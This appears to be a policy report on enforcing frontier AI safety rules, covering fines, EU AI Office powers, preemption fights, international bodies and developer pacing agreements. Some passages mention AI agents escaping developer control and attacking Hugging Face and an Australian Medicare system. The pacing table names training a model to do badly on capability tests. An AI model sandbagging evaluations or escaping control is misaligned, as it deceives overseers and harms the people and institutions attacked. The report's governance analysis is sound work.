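|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 8 or 23 minutes |
| US Senate bill of September 2026 | $250,000 per violation per day | 2 minutes for each day of violation |
| EU AI Act | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | About 11 days, if revenue the year before was as high |

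According to the California Legislature's analysis, amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Even $10 million is only 78 minutes of revenue. Only the Attorney General can sue for the fine. A court could add up fines for several violations, but it would take almost 2,300 maximum fines to reach $2.3 billion.

Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that the Senate bill from Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would also create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. A daily fine gives a company a reason to end a violation quickly, but at $250,000 a day, a single violation would have to last about 25 years to cost $2.3 billion.

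Only the EU's maximum fine comes close. If Anthropic earned $17 billion every quarter for a year, 3% of its turnover would be $2.04 billion, enough to deter the breach if the chance of punishment were above 28%. But under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the percentage applies to turnover in "the preceding financial year". In EU competition law that means the year before the decision, and the AI Act probably works the same way. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. If that was a typical quarter, the most the Commission could fine it in 2026 is about $170 million. That is less than the assumed gain, so it wouldn't deter the breach even if punishment were certain.

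The maximum fine rises if a company grows while under investigation, but delay also makes the fine less of a deterrent. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court. For a company that discounts future costs by 20% a year, a $2.04 billion fine in five years is equivalent to $0.82 billion today. If the company has a one-in-four chance of paying it, the expected cost is about $0.2 billion, well below the gain.

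### What a developer may fear more than a fine

Losing a market can cost more than any of these fines. If we also assume that a fifth of Anthropic's revenue comes from the EU, a suspension there would cost it $37 million a day, which would match the $2.3 billion fine in about two months. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects the EU to issue more corrective orders than large fines in its first year of enforcement. He says in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) that an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt more than a one-off penalty. But officials may hesitate to suspend a model that hospitals and banks rely on.

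Reputation matters most when customers who hear about a breach can switch to another developer. A bank choosing between two equally good models may avoid the developer that lied to a regulator, but it may care less about the lie if the other developer's model is much worse. Enforcers can strengthen the effect on reputation with little effort by publishing what they find.

Personal liability adds the threat of prison, which a company can't face. In 2017, American courts imprisoned two Volkswagen employees for their part in cheating emissions tests with software that recognised when a car was being tested. The fines under SB 53 and Article 101 fall on companies, not executives. A legislature could require a named executive to certify each report to the regulator, with penalties for knowingly signing a false one. It would be wise to limit personal liability to lying and concealment, since safety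 researchers who feared prison for an honest mistake would move to other work.

### The first requests from Brussels

The EU's duties for general-purpose models had applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. The Commission's powers began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on 26 August, so Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies, but did not name them (*EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, The Star, 2026).

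Mondaq describes two sets of questions. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the AI Office's informal talks on compliance. These companies were asked for the summaries and for an account of how they respect copyright. So the figure of 30 is a poor guide to how many frontier developers had to answer questions about safety.

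Some developers received no request. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the Commission was already in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). This fits the policy in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, which calls such talks a "first tool of choice" and keeps formal powers for cases where they aren't enough.

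By 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies, including some from Chinese companies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). By early December the Commission had announced no fine, restriction or formal proceeding against a model developer. That is a normal pace for an EU investigation, but GPT-6, GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 came out in the meantime.

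### From a question to a recall

The Commission can go further if the answers don't satisfy it:

1. **Requests for information.** Each request must state its legal basis, what the company has to supply and by when, and the possible fines. The documents are titled "Simple request for information", but under the European Commission's *Article 91* a model provider has to answer.
2. **Evaluation.** The AI Office can test a model itself or through independent experts, after consulting a board of member states. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can do so if the company's information is insufficient for judging compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk.
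3. **Correction or restriction.** The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission tell a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can demand measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". If a developer offers commitments of its own, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.
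4. **Fines.** The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, ignores or misleads a request, refuses access to a model, or fails to carry out a measure. The developer first sees the preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to reply. It can then go to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel the fine or change it in either direction.

The procedural rules that the Commission adopted in July make its power to evaluate models unusually strong. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) lets officials ask for a model's weights and source code, and for every kind of access that the company gives its own employees. They can also make the company turn off logging that would show what they are testing. METR, by comparison, had to negotiate with Anthropic for less access than this. When choosing outside experts, the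 Commission has to consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in the past 12 months.

The same regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the rules. To block Fable 5 this way, officials would have had to identify a likely violation of the AI Act, whereas the American order required only a letter about exports. The Commission's power is narrower, but developers can know in advance what might trigger it.

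These powers, like the duties they enforce, probably don't cover unreleased research prototypes. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Who has the staff and who has the powers

Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office has over 140 employees, more than 40 of them in its safety unit. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that most of the unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Soares put the unit at 38 in July. By either count, the unit has little more than one person for each company that received a request in August, and the same people also have to follow new models, prepare tests and answer incident reports. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office, but its members have other jobs.

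The bodies that oversee frontier developers compare as follows. The British and American budget figures come from the institutes' own publications and Congress's 2024 spending law.

| Body | Resources | Can it demand access to a model? | Can it seek a fine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Over 40 people in the safety unit | Yes | Yes, through the Commission |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff | No | No |
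| CAISI (United States) | Up to $10 million in 2024, for its predecessor | No | No |
| California | 10 positions and $2.8 million for SB 53 | SB 53 gives no such power | Yes, if the Attorney General sues |

Britain has the best-funded testers but can't compel a developer to cooperate with them, while California can go to court but has hardly anyone to look for violations.

The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists California's ten positions among the spending proposed for 2026–27. The state's Department of Justice would get $2.2 million and eight people, whom the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) describes as attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries. According to that analysis, the department had told legislators that it couldn't carry out the law without extra money. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives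 the incident reports, would get two people and $618,000, slightly less than the three people and $668,000 the agenda proposes for the office to help cities and counties plan for household pets in evacuations.

Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter, so its operating costs were about $17.6 billion, or $191 million a day. It spends the equivalent of California's annual budget for SB 53 in 21 minutes, and of the British institute's in about half a day. A regulator doesn't have to match this, since most of the money goes on computing power for training models and serving customers, but it does have to compete for the same people. The British institute has advertised research jobs at up to £145,000, which is very high for the civil service. In 2025 Anthropic was advertising research engineering jobs in San Francisco at over $300,000, plus shares that could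 be worth far more.

More staff would also make the existing fines more effective. If better monitoring raised the chance of punishment from one in four to one in two, the fine needed in the worked example would fall from $2.3 billion to $1.1 billion, well below the EU's ceiling for a company earning $68 billion a year. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. At $300,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $48 million a year. A levy of 0.1% on that one company's revenue would raise $68 million a year. Industry levies already fund bank supervisors in many countries, including New York's Department of Financial Services, which houses the state's new office for frontier AI.

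### Depending on the companies

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises. It can happen without bribes if officials deal with the companies every day but rarely with the public, if they hope to work for those companies later, or if the agency has another task that conflicts with supervision. The US Minerals Management Service policed the safety of offshore oil drilling and also collected billions of dollars in royalties from it. The government broke up the agency after the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 people in 2010.

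AI regulators often have a similar second task. The AI Office's new lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, will help with innovation and adoption as well as model testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). In the United States, CAISI tests models and is the industry's main point of contact in the government. One person can do both jobs honestly, but a finding that delays a popular model makes it harder to promote adoption or work with the industry.

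Capture is hard to recognise because it can look like good cooperation from outside. Developers that talk regularly with the AI Office may have avoided the August requests because they had already handed over everything officials needed, or because they had learned that friendly meetings prevent formal requests. The fines for misleading answers apply to formal requests, so a developer risks less by being vague in a meeting. The Commission could resolve much of the doubt by publishing how many problems it found in these talks, how many the companies fixed and how long the fixes took. Finding problems year after year without ever using its formal powers would be a strong sign of capture.

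Companies can also weaken a regulator before it starts work. Besides cutting the fine, the amendments to SB 53 limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and made assessments of internal use confidential. The bill's opponents included the state's Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups. But Governor Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill the year before, so SB 53's author may have accepted weaker terms to get a law passed.

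Even an independent agency may see only what developers choose to show it. The Commission's first questionnaires asked companies to describe their own safety measures. An agency with other sources can check such answers, and California's investigators found far more losses of control at OpenAI than the company had published. The EU has opened an anonymous channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on another developer's model. But its ordinary complaint form excludes model developers' duties, according to Help Net Security. A hospital attacked by a model it never used has no dedicated way to tell the AI Office that the developer broke those duties.

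### When enforcement brings retaliation

Regulators also have to consider how other governments may retaliate. In September 2025 the European Commission delayed an antitrust fine on Google for several days while its trade commissioner worried about American tariffs, according to press reports. It then fined the company €2.95 billion, and President Trump threatened a trade investigation the same day. In December the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the EU's law on online platforms. Within three weeks the US government barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who championed that law, from entering the country. It also named European companies it might restrict in return, including the AI developer Mistral.

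Both fines went ahead, so threats don't always work. They are more likely to keep officials from opening a case, or to make them start with a small company that has no powerful government behind it. Outsiders can't see those decisions, but a legislature can make them harder to hide by requiring the regulator to examine every large developer on a fixed timetable and to publish its reasons for closing a case.

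Retaliation is expensive for a state even when its regulator doesn't give in. California's proposed budget would give its Department of Justice an extra $10 million a year to defend the state against legal action by the federal government. That money is for all such disputes, not just those about AI, but it is more than four times what the department would get to enforce SB 53.

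## Dividing authority between states, nations and international bodies

A few companies in the United States and China build models that people use almost everywhere, so a developer's decision in San Francisco can expose a hospital in Melbourne to attack. No level of government can manage such risks alone. A state attorney general can take up residents' complaints and sue a company that deceives its customers. Testing whether a model helps with weapons takes classified knowledge that only national governments have. Only an agreement between countries could assure an American developer that a Chinese rival will slow down too.

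### Washington against the states

In the United States, states have written the binding safety rules for frontier developers, and the federal government has spent a year trying to stop them. The Constitution lets valid federal law override state law, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can expressly forbid states to regulate a subject. Courts also set aside state laws that conflict with federal law or intrude on a field Congress has reserved for itself. Preemption requires a federal law, and Congress has passed none on frontier AI safety.

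President Trump therefore couldn't cancel state AI laws by himself. His order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), instead told the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge them. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify "onerous" state AI laws, and states that had them would lose some federal broadband money. The order also told the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful answers. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a draft statement that a law like Colorado's is preempted where it conflicts with federal regulation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Under *Loper Bright*, courts wouldn't have to defer to the FTC's interpretation.

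The task force has achieved little in court. In April the Justice Department (2026) joined xAI's suit against a Colorado law on AI discrimination in decisions such as hiring and mortgage lending, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The department's announcement credited two other divisions. *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the department didn't immediately answer when Axios asked whether the suit was part of the work started by the order. Colorado replaced the law in May, before any judge ruled on it. In August the department backed xAI again, against Minnesota's ban on services that create nude images of real people, as The New Republic reported in *Trump’s DOJ and Elon Musk Think AI Has a Right to Turn*. Neither case concerned a frontier safety law. In October the department merged the task force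 into a new one that mainly coordinates cases against people who misuse AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*.

Political pressure has worked better than litigation, at least in Republican states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a frontier AI law with the same computation threshold as California's. In February the White House told the state senate's leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a primary by more than two to one and plans to bring the bill back. Illinois and New York, both run by Democrats, went ahead with their laws.

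### What Congress has tried

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | For how long | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the 2025 budget bill | AI laws in general | Ten years | Removed by the Senate, 99 to 1 |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models | Three years | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks | No end date | In committee, lapses in January |
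| Trahan's rewrite, November 2026 | Only laws less protective than the federal one | Not yet clear | Outline published, full text not released |

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American Act, which would have preempted state laws for three years. The preemption clause had already brought Trahan significant criticism, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In a letter of 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that companies would use the three-year freeze to get state laws struck down in court. The draft would also have given CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). That is ten times the most CAISI's predecessor could spend in 2024.

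The sponsors then turned the part on frontier models into the FRONTIER Act. They say in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) that a uniform standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists employee whistleblower protections in the earlier draft, but they don't appear in the sponsors' summary of the new bill.

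*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) forbids states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three areas. A court could read "new" as exempting laws that states passed before the Act. The sponsors evidently meant to block those laws too, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says the clause is aimed at laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois. States could still enforce general laws, so California could probably continue its public nuisance suit against OpenAI. State attorneys general could also enforce the federal duties, unless the US Attorney General had already sued over the same violation.

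For at least six months, the bill could leave developers with weaker duties than they have now. It gives a Commerce official 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, but its section on state laws has no delayed start. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, wants state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements are ready, according to a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases.

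Trahan's rewrite would make the federal law a floor, so states could require more. But it isn't always obvious which of two laws is stricter. Suppose the federal law gave developers 15 days to report any escape of a model from their control, and a state gave them 72 hours but covered only escapes that injured someone. The state's rule would have a shorter deadline but cover fewer incidents. A court might strike it down or keep both rules, in which case developers would have to follow two systems.

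### One national rule or many

Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, argues that inconsistent state laws are hard for companies to follow and especially expensive for small ones (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). CCIA's chief economist estimates that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, 131 of which passed in 2025, rather than only those on frontier safety. Schruers's argument is weak for frontier safety because the three main state laws define a frontier model in nearly the same way, and the companies they cover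 can easily afford to file three reports.

A better reason for a national rule is that states lack the means to supervise frontier developers. California proposed ten positions for SB 53, and even if all fifty states hired ten people each, they would have no access to the federal government's weapons experts. Fiefia himself would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states.

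The case for state action is that Congress has had years to act and hasn't. Fiefia objects to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". States can also act when a federal administration is unwilling to, or when it treats one developer as a political enemy. California's investigators found out how often OpenAI had lost control of its agents. A federal law is the better place for tests, thresholds and the power to stop a release. But Congress should displace state duties only once federal duties are working, and it should let states help enforce the federal ones.

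The elections of November 2026 made it much less likely that Congress will simply forbid state rules. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to support a new law. President Trump could also veto it, and if every member votes, overriding him takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. States may move faster than Congress, since Democrats won full control of six more state governments and attorney general offices in five states, including Texas and Ohio.

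### Countries that host no frontier developer

Most governments have to regulate models that companies build abroad. Schwab and colleagues studied nineteen of these jurisdictions, including Kenya, Brazil, Japan and Britain, plus the EU. In June and July 2026, five researchers searched official texts for rules in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models or verifying claims about them, prohibiting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded an area as having no rules only after they had finished the search and an outside expert had seen the results. They left out defence, court rulings and companies' voluntary promises.

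Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas. Eleven covered all four, though only five had more than one provision in each. Only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law, and the rest were in documents such as guidance and national strategies. Four-fifths of the bodies responsible got their mandates before general-purpose AI was a regulatory category, so reports of AI incidents often go through channels meant for other things. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Almost every body that evaluates models lacked the power to act on what it found.

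These figures count provisions and don't measure how much effect each one has. The researchers normally made one record for each section of a document, so a law with many short sections counts for more than an equally strict law with a few long ones. The figures also list France and Germany separately from the EU, although the EU's AI Act binds companies in both countries. The finding about evaluation duties is more reliable because it doesn't depend on counting.

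Australia plans to become an exception. On 10 November 2026, less than two months after the public learned of the Medicare breach, its government announced mandatory duties for every frontier AI company that wants to operate there. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), companies would have to secure their models throughout development and use, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks, allow independent evaluation, rapidly report incidents to the government, and adapt as standards change. A new regulator would enforce the duties, with technical help from Australia's AI Safety Institute.

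The reporting duty would fix a weakness that the breach exposed, since even a prompt report under SB 53 would have gone to officials in California. But the government has published no bill, start date or definition of a frontier company, and hasn't said how quickly companies must report. It also hasn't decided whether officials could use a report against the company that sent it. A parliamentary committee recommended expanding the limits on such use. The announcement didn't mention such limits, although the government accepted a separate review's recommendation to explore them.

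### What access to a market can buy

An Australian regulator can't search an office in San Francisco, but it can fine a company's local business or keep its products out of the country. How much a developer will do to stay depends on how much it earns there. Suppose a developer takes in $68 billion a year, 2% of it, or $1.36 billion, from Australia. It would be worth spending $20 million a year on an incident-reporting system to keep that revenue. But if Australia's rules slowed three worldwide releases a year, and each delay cost $0.57 billion, the company would lose $1.7 billion, more than it earns in Australia. It would do better to leave the country or release its models there later than elsewhere. A government whose market provided a fifth of the company's revenue, or $13.6 billion, could insist on the delays, and so could ten countries of Australia's size acting together.

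Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over how far such leverage reaches. One side argues that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give detailed safety documents only to the countries that require them, so the EU's AI rules won't spread as its privacy rules did. The other side argues that the EU code of practice governs how developers build and test the model itself, and that making a different model for each market would cost too much. Both can be right, but about different duties. Developers can easily limit disclosure to one country, but if a test leads them to remove a dangerous ability before release, that protects people in every country that gets the model.

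Anton Leicht, whose work Schwab and colleagues set out to test, thinks countries without frontier developers should focus on how people use AI, because these countries can't constrain its development. Using their leverage does have drawbacks. In 2024 Meta withheld a model that handles images from the EU, citing unpredictable rules, so European companies had to do without it. A country that shuts out a model loses its benefits and may face retaliation from Washington. But Leicht's advice would not have helped with the Medicare breach, because no Australian had deployed the agent.

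### Four jobs for international bodies

| Job | A body that does it in another field | What exists for frontier AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | International AI Safety Report, a UN scientific panel | Access to developers' unpublished results |
| Common standards | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | General management standards, a network of government testers | Agreed tests and limits for dangerous abilities |
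| Inspection | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Nothing | A right of entry, and something inspectors can measure |
| Control of dangerous technology | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Each country's own export controls | Agreement among the main suppliers |

Scientific assessment is the easiest of these jobs because it binds nobody. The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has appeared since 2025, and the UN General Assembly appointed a panel of 40 experts in February 2026 over American opposition. Neither gives anyone the power to make a developer hand over test results.

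Chinese and Western specialists already agree on much of what is missing. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026), a report led by researchers from Beijing and Cambridge with contributions from Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, calls for comparable safety tests, checks on whether developers keep their commitments, and joint responses to incidents. Of the 24 countries whose readiness it assessed, fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report reflects its contributors' views, and no government has to act on it.

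Aviation offers a possible model for enforcing a common standard without a world regulator. ICAO sets safety standards and audits governments rather than airlines. If the United States finds that a country's oversight falls below those standards, it won't let that country's airlines add flights to American airports. Countries could similarly admit AI models only from states whose supervision met a common standard, which would combine the leverage of many small markets.

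Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a less demanding step on 30 November 2026. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a Manchester Compact on human control of AI. The Compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Its main advantage is that the G20 includes both the United States and China. An agreement to tell other governments about incidents would have helped Australia more than any existing international arrangement. But G20 declarations aren't legally binding, and Britain would be asking others to accept independent checks that its own law doesn't require. The Compact would be most useful if it specified who must warn whom after an incident, and how soon.

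Schwab and colleagues also summarise a more pessimistic view from Chatham House, a British think tank, which expects meaningful global coordination only after a cross-border crisis, because private companies hold the data on what models can do and rival states won't bind themselves. Australia's response to the Medicare breach partly supports this. The government produced a plan only after a foreign agent got into one of its systems, and the plan is national.

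### How China regulates its developers

China has had binding rules for generative AI since August 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launching a service capable of influencing public opinion. Official technical guidance from 2024 says a model should refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought not to answer, and no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer.

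China thus already has the kind of system that American critics of licensing fear, and much of it serves to control political speech. The 2023 rules also exempt research and internal use that doesn't reach the Chinese public, so they might not cover an experimental agent like the ones that attacked Hugging Face. The EU's definition probably wouldn't cover one either.

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models and agents. The draft covers deploying a restricted model abroad but excludes access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases. Until the ministry settles the list, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. The controls could help China keep its best methods from competitors but would do little to keep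 dangerous abilities from users in other countries.

American export controls focus on chips and depend heavily on politics. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had yet shipped. Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, a loophole the department addressed only in November. Each government uses export controls to get ahead of the other, which makes the controls a poor basis for mutual restraint.

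### Why a model is harder to inspect than uranium

The IAEA's inspectors keep accounts of a physical substance. They treat about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for a bomb, and they can weigh it, seal it and measure its radiation to check whether any is missing. The same accounting would not reveal that someone had copied a model's weights, because the original stays in place. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. An inspector who could examine the weights could also steal them, which makes both companies and governments reluctant to let inspectors in.

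Chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, because they are physical objects that few companies can make. Inspectors could count them and check how they were being used. A data centre with 50,000 chips provides 438 million chip-hours a year. The training run in the earlier worked example, which came just below California's threshold, would use 54 million of them, or 12%. That would be hard to hide in one data centre, but if a developer could divide the run among ten of them, it would use only 1.2% of each one's annual capacity. If better methods halved the computation needed every year, training a model with the same ability would take 3.4 million chip-hours after four years, less than 1% of one data centre's annual capacity.

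Inspection would therefore work best for the largest new training runs and would have to extend to smaller ones each year. Before 1991, nuclear inspectors visited only the sites Iraq had declared and missed its secret weapons programme. An AI inspectorate would face the same problem with undeclared data centres, although big ones use so much electricity that they are hard to hide.

### What open-weight models do to national rules

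A government can order a developer within its borders not to publish a model's weights. If a developer in another country publishes the weights of a similar model, the government can still stop local companies from hosting or selling that model, but it can do little about a criminal who has a copy. California's threshold, an American shutdown order and an Australian penalty all lose much of their effect if a comparable model is available to download. Less than six weeks after Fable 5 was released, China's Kimi K3 had largely caught up with it.

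Countries without frontier developers still have reasons to welcome open-weight models. The order against Fable 5 cut off Anthropic's foreign customers overnight, but nobody can cut off a hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers. These countries may hesitate to join an agreement that restricts open models unless it also guarantees them access to closed ones.

As long as one capable country allows open release, limits on dangerous abilities elsewhere mainly delay their spread. If open models can find the same software flaws six months after closed ones, hospitals and banks have six months to repair their systems. Governments can help by giving defenders early access to the closed model and paying for repairs that small hospitals can't afford. But there may be no equivalent repair for a model that helps someone make a virus. For that danger, the countries able to build such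 models would have to agree, before the first copy is online, on what nobody may release.

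## Letting competitors agree to slow down

Governments may take years to agree on limits, but developers could slow down sooner by agreeing among themselves. A pacing agreement limits how fast its members increase their models' capabilities. A bare promise to "slow down" would leave companies A and B each free to decide what slow means, so the agreement has to specify:

- the quantity it limits;
- how to measure that quantity in the same way at both companies;
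- who checks the measurements, and what the checker may see and report;
- what happens after a breach, including whether the other company may then go ahead;
- what lifts the limit.

Any quantity the companies choose leaves a way round the limit:

| What the agreement limits | How to check it | How a company could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | Records of chip use | Find methods that need less computation |
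| Use of AI in AI research | Logs of what the company's models worked on | Label capability research as safety research |
| Scores on capability tests | An outside evaluator runs the tests | Train the model to do badly on them |
| Waiting time before a new model helps build the next one | Dates in the company's logs | Keep working with a slightly older model |

A delay in public release would be easier to check than any of these. But ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that a delay isn't really pacing, because the company can keep improving its models in the meantime.

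### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer, which he calls recursive self-improvement. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that the essay doesn't explain how he reached that forecast. The date is a guess, but even if it is wrong, slowing down is justified if capabilities are growing faster than developers' control over them.

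Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about how a dangerous one might behave. Now he believes an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives a team of outsiders lasting access like an employee's. The team checks whether the company follows its safety practices, reports incidents and helps assess the training process as well as finished models.
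2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. A company can take this step without an agreement with its rivals, so antitrust law is no obstacle, and it would make later promises easier to verify. But the evaluators would need a guaranteed right to tell the other members whether the company had kept to the limit. The agreement could have the evaluators report only that, to protect secrets like those Anthropic redacted from METR's November study.

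The second step is the pacing agreement itself. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, Amodei suggested limiting training computation, the kinds of training run and the use of AI to improve AI. Some coordination might need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions", according to a footnote in the essay. He would prefer regulation that binds every American frontier developer, including unwilling ones, according to a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. But because laws take time, he wants companies to start setting standards together now, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

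Sam Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but thought research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead delay releasing new capabilities to the public. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was also supportive. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that President Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

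Competition with China also limits how far Amodei thinks American companies can slow down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes his warning that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead. ChinaTalk puts that lead at six to seven months, well short of the year or two he hopes to gain. However, ChinaTalk also estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't closely follow American work. A slower American frontier would give them less to follow, so they would probably slow down too. Qian doubts that any lead would be enough for Washington, because nobody Qian asked there could say how large it needed to be.

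### What Anthropic and OpenAI did alone

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing. One speed limit would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor. Anthropic says it will voluntarily wait 14 days.

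Suppose a developer takes 120 days to build each model with the previous one's help, so it builds about three a year. A 14-day wait after each model would cut that to 2.7 a year, and a 90-day wait to 1.7, if all work on the next model stopped during the wait. The real effect would be smaller, because staff and older models can keep working.

Anthropic has also put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller-scale research continues, and the company will extend the delay if its security isn't good enough by January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company had seen the original date, and that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. Both objections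 are good reasons not to treat the delay as proof of restraint, and to have embedded evaluators, who could compare the company's plans with its training logs.

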